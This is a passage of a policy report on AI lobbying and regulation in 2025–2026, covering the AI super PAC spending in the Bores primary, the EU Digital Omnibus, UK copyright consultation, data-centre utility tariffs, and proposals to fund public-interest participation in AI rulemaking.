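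*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million and Public First the remaining $13 million or so, though other counts of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). With a further group's contribution, spending in support of Bores totaled nearly $19 million.

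Bores lost by about four points. Lasher won 39 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, 11 percent.

Outside spending on the two front-runners was roughly even, with $19 million on the losing side and about $18 million that worked in Lasher's favour. The latter includes Leading the Future's $8 million campaign and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which Rogelberg mentions but most summaries of the AI fight leave out. Lasher also had the endorsements of Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman (City & State, *Micah takes Manhattan*, 2026). Those endorsements could easily account for four points.

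The result is even weaker evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because those who cared strongly about regulating AI could have chosen either candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and told the two AI companies in the victory speech that neither would be giving instructions.

#### Rival readings of the result

Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attack backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores was little known at the start, and candidates usually gain support as voters learn who they are. Nearly $19 million of friendly advertising would also have helped. Encode is also a party to the wider fight.

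Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI, took a similar view from the other side, saying in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, given Lasher's position on data centres. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown that the AI safety movement could raise money. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress was sceptical, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

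Kovacevich also argues that the networks aimed the campaign partly at other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an expensive attack if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wanted them to expect help. If so, who won the seat matters less than what hundreds of state legislators concluded from watching the campaign.

Some evidence suggests that the threat didn't work. On the same day, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a race for Utah's state Senate after refusing White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and openly criticising AI super PACs. But a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record, so a search for examples will mostly find legislators who defied the threat.

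#### What the networks did afterwards

An anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. The group could have afforded to, since its lead committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

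The network spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its only large expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Public First had spent just $1.1 million on general election races by 26 October. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle. The two networks' fight over Bores accounts for more than a quarter of that.

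Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had discovered how unpopular AI was. A poll in three Midwestern states found that about three-quarters of likely voters would be less inclined to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. But a rival super PAC commissioned that poll, and people who dislike such money may still vote based on other issues. In a larger survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

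Spending on safe seats could also be a sensible way to build goodwill with likely winners. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, deliberately does this, according to White. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could then advertise a success rate of about 92 percent, but that rate is almost no evidence of whether its money changed any result. The same caution applies to AI groups that publish lists of winners they supported.

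### The EU's Digital Omnibus

Public-interest groups in Brussels were also defending existing law, but with less success than their American counterparts. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November.

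More than 120 civil society organisations and unions had already urged the Commission to leave the protections alone. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing* sets out their argument that the package would reverse safeguards for people subject to high-risk AI and create legal uncertainty for business by rewriting laws that had only just passed. It also asks foundations for money to fight the proposal, because groups that had planned to help enforce the Act now had to defend it.

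Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026.

| Issue | Before | Commission's proposal | May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Up to December 2027, sooner if standards were ready | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Up to August 2028, sooner if standards were ready | August 2028 |
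| Public registration of systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Dropped | Kept |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

The groups lost on the most important point. Companies got a 16-month delay for the first category, two-thirds of what the chief executives had requested. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 will lack protections that the original Act would have provided by then. Machinery makers, backed by the German government, also won an exemption from the direct application of the high-risk duties.

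Keeping the register was a smaller success. Without it, outsiders would not have known when a company had decided that its own system was not high-risk, so they could not have questioned the decision. Campaigners had asked for the register to be kept, but so had the EU's data protection authorities, whose formal opinion MEPs could cite without seeming to side with activists. The ban on sexual images followed a scandal in January 2026, when users of Musk's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of them.

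Lobbying by big technology companies is one explanation for the delay, and the record of meetings in Brussels is consistent with it. A more practical explanation is that the committees writing the technical standards were badly behind schedule, so companies could fairly say they didn't know how to comply. Many of the loudest requests for delay also came from European manufacturers and national governments, whose requests MEPs find harder to dismiss than Meta's.

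The timing also helped those who wanted a postponement. A group defending the status quo can normally win by dragging out negotiations, but here the Act's deadline was approaching. Many governments thought it would be chaotic to let the duties start without standards, so every month of argument increased the pressure to postpone them.

### Copyright and AI in the UK

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. It preferred an exception that would let developers train on published work unless the owner had opted out. Google and OpenAI wanted developers to have even more freedom. Most creators wanted to keep the existing rule, under which a developer generally needs permission to copy their work.

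The creative industries had far more resources than a privacy charity. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of silent studios. National newspapers, whose own articles were at stake, ran the same campaign message on their front pages on the same day. Paul McCartney and Elton John spoke against the plan, which guaranteed press coverage that money could not have bought.

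They also had help in Parliament from Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and former film director, who proposed that AI companies be required to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this several times, and each time the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it. The Lords gave way in June 2025. In return, the government promised an economic assessment and a report on the subject within nine months.

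The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Only 3 percent of those who used the online form supported the government's preferred option, while 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of the public, but ministers could hardly present the figures as support for their option. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

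The campaign stopped a change in the law but did not obtain the new disclosure duty, even with Elton John's support. Without disclosure, an illustrator may have the right to refuse permission but no way to find out that a company has ignored it. Some people with a stake in the same law were much less famous than others. Hardly any newspaper readers will have heard of some of the libraries and researchers that wanted more freedom to analyse published texts by computer.

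### Explanations that compete with money

These contests point to at least five other explanations. The table covers one of them, which is whether the public-interest groups or their allies were defending existing law.

| Contest | Defending existing law | Result for public-interest groups or their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Groups and states | Won in 2025, with further attempts since |
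| SB 1047 | Most AI companies | Lost at the governor's desk |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Most AI companies | Won weaker laws than they first sought |
| Digital Omnibus | Groups | Lost on dates, won on registration |
| UK copyright | Creative industries | Stopped the exception, failed to get disclosure |

Groups or their allies were defending existing policy in three of the contests, and they did well in two. This fits the study of 98 American lobbying issues, in which even defenders with relatively little money usually kept existing policy in place for at least two years. The exception is the Omnibus, where the law had passed but its main duties hadn't started. Nobody had yet built a business or a regulator's office around those duties, and postponing them didn't take away anything people already had.

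Defending is easier mostly because a proposal can be stopped at any of several stages, known as veto points. The Senate could block the moratorium and Newsom could block SB 1047, and in each case the defenders needed to win only once, while a challenger has to win at every stage. A small group backing a proposal must therefore pay staff until it is signed, whereas a company opposing it can concentrate on the stage where it has the best chance.

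Public attention helped groups most when the question was simple, such as whether to ban state AI laws or whether a company may use a song without asking. The scandal over sexual images led to a new prohibition within months. Attention helped groups much less on the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that governors' staff negotiated in private, where the choice might be between two definitions of an incident.

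Allies in state government and business brought authority and money that the groups didn't have to raise, but these allies had their own aims. Republican governors wanted to keep their powers, and many would not support the laws that consumer groups want states to pass. Record companies want licence fees. A group that relies on such allies may not have their support in the next dispute.

Splits within the industry are perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI policy. Anthropic supported SB 53 while other developers were still objecting, so Newsom could sign a law on AI companies without appearing to attack all of them. By mid-2026 OpenAI had also begun to support some state safety rules. The New York primary was largely a contest between two groups of rich technology donors, and the side that favoured regulation had more of the AI money. Whether these splits help public-interest groups in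 the long run depends on how often the groups' interests coincide with Anthropic's.

### Why famous cases can't measure the effect of money

There are too few contests to separate the effects of money and at least five other factors. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium had a simple message, Republican allies and an existing law to defend, while the industry was divided and the moratorium faced a difficult vote. Any one of these might have been enough to defeat it, or all five might have been necessary. The contests also influenced each other. Newsom's veto shaped SB 53, SB 53 shaped the RAISE Act, and the RAISE Act led to the campaign against Bores.

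Relying on well-known cases adds a bias that probably makes money look less powerful than it is. Reporters write about a proposal when both sides fight hard over it, which usually means that somebody has found the resources to oppose the companies. If nobody opposes an industry request, there is no fight to report. A list of well-known contests therefore leaves out many of those in which the gap in resources was widest.

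Disputes over technical detail are especially easy to miss. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A one-line amendment raising either threshold could free several companies from the law or its strictest duties, but it would not draw celebrity protests. A standards committee's choice of test for a hiring system could matter just as much, but its members work on drafts for years and the drafts aren't public.

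Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing contests at random, as the 98-issue study did. For AI, a team could draw filings from the federal lobbying records, clauses from state bills and sections from draft standards, then interview both sides. Many of the cases would be dull, such as a changed definition that only three companies noticed, but leaving them out would again produce a sample made up mostly of fights that somebody could afford.

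## Applying the evidence to AI: which mechanisms fit where its rules are made

Paying for participation has its best record in utility regulation, where five conditions usually hold:

- The regulator decides similar questions repeatedly, so a group can use what it learned in one case in the next.
- The decision has to rest on a written record, and a court can overturn one that ignores important evidence.
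- Participants have a right to see the company's data.
- The outcome is measurable, usually as a price.
- The money comes from a secure source, such as a charge on customers' bills.

Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which of them a programme could do without. The table shows whether they hold in the main places where governments make AI rules.

| Condition | AI bills | US agency rules | EU standards and guidance | UK consultations |
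|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring proceeding | No, each bill is separate | Sometimes | Yes, over several years | Rarely |
| Binding written record | No | Yes | Partly, as a standard has to fit the AI Act | Partly, as officials must consider responses |
| Right to company data | No | No | No, only to drafts | No |
| Measurable outcome | Changes in the text | Changes in the text | Changes in the text | Changes in the text |
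| Secure payer | No | No | EU grants for a few organisations | No |

Legislation meets the fewest conditions. A legislator can read an excellent analysis of a bill and vote the other way without explaining why, and US law generally bars groups from spending federal grants on lobbying. Agency rulemaking meets the most, but only when the agency proposes a rule instead of requesting information.

Public-interest groups' lack of a right to company data is probably the hardest gap to fill. A group can judge from a published description whether a safety test is well designed, but not whether the model passed it. By contrast, the Oregon Public Utility Commission records that a judge in a 2024 rate case for the utility PacifiCorp partly granted a consumer group's motion to make the company produce documents. Outside experts in such cases usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see sensitive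 figures, and an AI regulator could use the same arrangement.

### Data centres in state utility cases

One part of AI policy already meets all five conditions. Utilities have to build substations, power lines and sometimes power plants to serve data centres, and state commissions decide who pays for them. If a data centre uses less power than it reserved, or closes early, other customers can end up paying for this infrastructure. Commissions deal with this through tariffs, which are published prices and terms for a type of customer. In *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, Martucci (2026) reports a sharp increase since early 2025 in tariffs for very large customers.

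Households usually have a representative in these cases. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026) counts consumer advocates in 44 states and the District of Columbia, some of them nonprofits. The average advocate has 18 staff and a budget of $4.2 million, compared with 200 staff and $30 million for the average commission.

#### Oregon

The question of what data centres should pay came up in a 2023 rate case for Portland General Electric (PGE). The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a nonprofit that represents households, expected to spend $88,636 on the case and asked for a grant of $70,909. The Oregon Public Utility Commission approved the board's budget in *Order No. 23-086* (2023). Oregon's utilities pay for these grants, and groups can receive some of the money in advance. The grants for the 2023 case are not evidence that public money paid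 for the work that followed.

In 2025 the commission opened a separate investigation, and the legislature passed the POWER Act, which requires a separate class of prices for large data centres. Legislation of this kind usually leads to a new rulemaking, but according to a presentation by Moser and Stevens, the commission used existing cases to avoid delay and duplication. Groups that had been working on the issue for two years could therefore continue that work.

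The parties filed three rounds of testimony, and the commissioners questioned them at a hearing in January 2026. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), issued in May, requires data centres to pay for at least 90 percent of the transmission and generation capacity in their contracts, whether or not they use it, and to pay the full cost of expanding the local network to serve them.

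The new prices took effect in July. Rates rose by an average of 29 percent for data centres and fell by 1.3 percent for households, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. A typical household saves $1.91 a month, or about $23 a year.

Public-interest groups can't take credit for all of that saving. The POWER Act already required the commission to protect other customers, and PGE itself proposed a formula that would charge more to the types of customer whose demand was growing. In its *CUB Opening Brief*, the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board argued that PGE's plan still didn't assign data centres their full costs. The board got part of what it wanted. The commission agreed to charge data centres directly for transmission lines that serve only one of them, and ordered a study of two substations that, according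 to the board, serve no households. The commission refused to change how its cost studies treat energy efficiency, because that was outside the scope of the case.

A surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the largest data centres is better evidence of influence, because it would probably not exist without the intervenors who asked for it, a tribal fisheries commission and a coalition of environmental groups. PGE, Amazon, an association of industrial customers and the utility commission's own staff opposed it, although the staff were willing to develop a voluntary version. The utility commissioners adopted it anyway, to fund home repairs, energy efficiency and similar help for households that struggle with their bills. A data centre with 100 megawatts of capacity that uses 80 percent of it on average will pay about $7 million a year.

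Lewis & Clark Law School's *Regulating the Rise of Data Centers in Oregon* describes how lawyers at a law school represented the environmental coalition. The coalition's success therefore depended on its right to take part and on free expert help, not necessarily on intervenor funding.

#### Ohio and Michigan

Ohio had decided a similar case in July 2025. The state's utility regulator adopted a settlement between the utility AEP Ohio, the regulator's own staff, the state's public advocate and others (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). According to the research organisation EPRI, the settlement makes new data centres above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve. The regulator rejected a rival settlement that data centre companies supported. The public advocate, the Office of the Ohio Consumers'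 Counsel, says in *Quick Facts* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the winning settlement and that their alternative would have shifted more costs onto households.

The advocate was on the winning side against four of the world's richest companies, but so were the utility, AEP, and the regulator's staff. AEP also benefits from the guaranteed payments. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) objects that nobody produced an analysis showing that the minimum payments protect other customers, and the association's expert testified that the payments could add several billion dollars in costs. The manufacturers have an interest in keeping their own bills down. But Ohio has published no equivalent of Oregon's $1.91 figure, so its result is harder to judge.

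Michigan's attorney general and several environmental and consumer groups asked for a contested case, a trial-like proceeding, on the terms that the utility Consumers Energy proposed for data centres. The utility opposed the request, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission. The groups were able to intervene, and in November 2025 the commission approved the terms with significant changes.

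Another Michigan utility, DTE, tried to avoid this process by asking the commission to approve a 19-year data centre contract without a public hearing. The data centre is part of the Stargate project, which OpenAI leads. Gander Newsroom explains that state law allows a fast review if a contract won't raise other customers' costs. CBS News reported that the attorney general wanted a full examination. The commission approved the deal that December, with conditions but without a contested case. The right to take part in a contested case does little good if a company can get its contract approved without one.

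### Which mechanism suits which venue

Intervenor funding suits agency proceedings that end in a written decision, because the agency can check what each group contributed. It would suit a federal or state agency that writes detailed rules under an AI law. It is a poor fit for legislation, because a group might work on a bill for two years, as Encode did in California, and never receive a decision that mentions the group.

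Advocacy grants are better for legislation and technical standards, where the work is continuous and much of it is informal. For *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate*, Katz and Schneider (2020) interviewed ten current and former utility advocates, who said that working groups, task forces and legislative hearings had become essential to their work. A fund that pays only for formal cases would not cover most of this work. Grants for standards work should last as long as the drafting, which takes several years. The EU already pays for some seats on standards committees, so it could add AI specialists without creating a new institution. Public grants for lobbying legislators are much more controversial, and groups will probably need private money for that.

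Consultation rules can apply wherever policymaking has a written stage, including British consultations and the EU's codes and guidance. They are the natural starting point in the UK, where AI policy has no regular proceeding and no obvious payer.

A single public advocate for AI would be harder to design. Katz and Schneider, who used to run such offices, describe advocates caught between customers who want support for solar panels and those who can't afford panels. The public's interests in AI are at least as divided. An illustrator may want strict copyright rules, while a small shop wants cheap images. Several funded groups could represent these differences better than one office, although an office could more easily get legal powers to see company data.

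### Proposals to pay for participation in AI policy

Most proposals for AI involve grants. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* presents a report that the Fund commissioned from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The report recommends that foundations fund groups to litigate, gather evidence and monitor AI systems under the AI Act, as well as to campaign. It forecast that the important details would be settled within two years, but the Digital Omnibus later postponed the main high-risk duties. Grants based on the original timetable could therefore run out before there is much to enforce. The proposal also relies on private money, and the Fund is one of the organisations that would distribute it.

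The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed that the EU pay for a wider range of civil society organisations to work on AI standards. Another idea, from the study of technical expertise that the Fund and Civitates commissioned, is to give groups some of the fees and fines that the EU collects from online platforms. California's privacy law already sets aside a small share of penalty money for grants, including some for nonprofits that promote privacy.

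Conservative members of the European Parliament, by contrast, want to restrict EU grants to NGOs. Funding for technical experts on standards committees might still be allowed, since their work is easier to distinguish from lobbying, but funding for an organisation's policy director probably wouldn't be.

### What intervenor funding for one AI rule might cost

Suppose a US agency proposes a rule on AI systems that screen job applicants, and agrees to pay a union, a disability charity and a group of researchers who audit algorithms. If each claims 1,500 hours at $300 an hour, or $450,000, the three claims would total $1.35 million.

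| Hours claimed by each group | $200 an hour | $300 an hour | $450 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $300,000 | $450,000 | $675,000 |
| 1,500 | $900,000 | $1.35 million | $2.03 million |
| 3,000 | $1.8 million | $2.7 million | $4.05 million |

The middle figure is probably high. Fifteen hundred hours is about nine months of full-time work for one person. In June 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN $133,692 for its work on a pilot project to replace gas with electricity. In March, the commission awarded it $109,698 for a case about wildfire costs. Three claims the size of the June award would cost about $400,000. But good AI engineers are expensive, and a group new to the subject would need more hours than TURN, which has decades of experience.

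#### Who might pay

Congress could pay from the agency's budget, but it ended the Federal Trade Commission's programme after businesses objected to the groups receiving the money. A levy on AI developers would be more secure. If ten companies with annual revenue above $500 million shared the $1.35 million equally, each would pay $135,000, or less than 0.03 percent of its revenue.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because utilities can recover such a levy from their customers, while an AI company has no guarantee of recovering it and competes with foreign developers that might not pay. The amount is too small to affect competition much, but the companies would still object to funding their critics.

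#### How to judge a contribution without a price

California's system pays for hours rather than a share of the savings, so it doesn't need a price to decide what to pay. In a claim to the California Public Utilities Commission about the utility PG&E, for example, TURN listed its argument that a forecast lacked supporting data and its proposal for a cut-off date in August 2026.

An AI agency could judge specific arguments in the same way. Suppose the disability charity shows that a proposed test would miss hiring software that marks down people with speech impairments. If the agency adds a test for this, the charity has clearly contributed. If the agency uses the evidence but chooses a different solution, the charity should still be paid. So should a group whose evidence persuades the agency to keep a protection that companies want removed, even though the text of the rule doesn't change.

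A dollar figure matters more when someone asks whether the whole programme is worth its cost. Oregon can report a saving of $1.91 a month, but an AI agency could report only that hiring software must pass a better test. That would make the programme harder to defend at budget time, even if the test prevented a lot of discrimination.

### When legislatures create public advocates

In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied why 31 of 46 US states created utility consumer advocates between 1970 and 1995. They estimated how likely a state without an advocate was to create one in a given year.

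Rising costs were part of the reason. The oil price increase of 1974 made a new advocate about two and a half times as likely that year. But politics mattered more. If Democrats controlled both the governorship and the legislature, the chance of a new advocate was 20 percent when their hold on power was weakest and less than 1 percent when it was strongest. The researchers measured the party's hold on power by how long it had held the governorship and how many seats it had in the legislature over the previous six years.

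They reason that a party that expects to lose power wants to leave behind an organisation that will keep arguing for its policies. Once an advocate exists, it has supporters who will defend it, and they knew of no state that had abolished one. A party that expects to stay in office can supervise the regulator itself and would rather keep the freedom to change course. The pattern was strong for advocates that represented households and small businesses, and absent for those that also represented industry.

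Holburn and Vanden Bergh also report that Democratic control made a government more than four times as likely to create an advocate, but that figure is for a government with an unusually weak hold on power. Their coefficients imply that a Democratic government of average security had about a 3 percent chance of creating one each year, barely above the 2.6 percent for other governments. Democratic control therefore seems to have mattered much less on its own than in combination with a weak hold on power.

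Electricity bills could again create pressure for reform. PGE's bills have risen by nearly 50 percent in five years, and the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board calculated that data centre growth in one city cost the utility $210 million last year, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026). Oregon already had an advocate, so its legislature changed the pricing rules instead of creating one.

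Most other harms from AI don't show up on a monthly bill. Job applicants may never learn that software rejected them, so they have little reason to demand an advocate. A wave of layoffs or a major scandal might have the same effect as oil prices did in the 1970s. If the pattern holds, a legislature would be most likely to act when a majority that favours AI regulation expects to lose the next election. California's Democrats, whose majority is secure, would have less reason to act than a party with a narrow majority elsewhere.

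This is a rough guide at best, because it comes from 31 decisions made decades ago. AI also divides the parties differently. Republican governors helped defend state AI laws in 2025, so an advocate for AI might not depend on Democrats.

### Objections

Cost is the weakest objection. The hypothetical $1.35 million for one proceeding is 18 percent of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Twenty such proceedings a year would cost $27 million, plus salaries for the staff who check the claims.

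Delay is a more serious problem. Oregon took three years to get from the 2023 rate case to new prices for data centres. That is tolerable for a substation that will last for decades, but developers replace AI models within months, so a rule could be out of date before the hearings ended. Most of the delay comes from trial-like procedures, however, so an agency that paid groups to write better comments within the normal comment period would add little or no delay.

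Officials would also have to choose who speaks for the public. Oregon pays groups that represent different types of customer, including large industrial ones. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 23-085* (2023) approved the budget of the Alliance of Western Energy Consumers, which sought $50,000 and later opposed the surcharge to help poorer households. The state has a separate $500,000-a-year fund for groups that represent low-income customers and communities that bear more than their share of environmental harm, according to Moser (2024). For AI, officials would have to decide whether to fund businesses that use hiring software as well as the applicants they screen. Leaving that decision to an independent board could make it less political.

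Private donors already pay for some of this work. Public First Action has raised over $80 million, enough for 59 proceedings like the hypothetical one, so a shortage of money can't be the whole problem. Donors could pay for expert comments on AI rules now, but they can't give a group the right to see a company's test results or to have an agency respond to its evidence. A government with little to spend could start by granting those rights and let groups find their own funding, as Oregon's environmental coalition did. Groups without donors or a friendly law school would still need public funding to use those rights.
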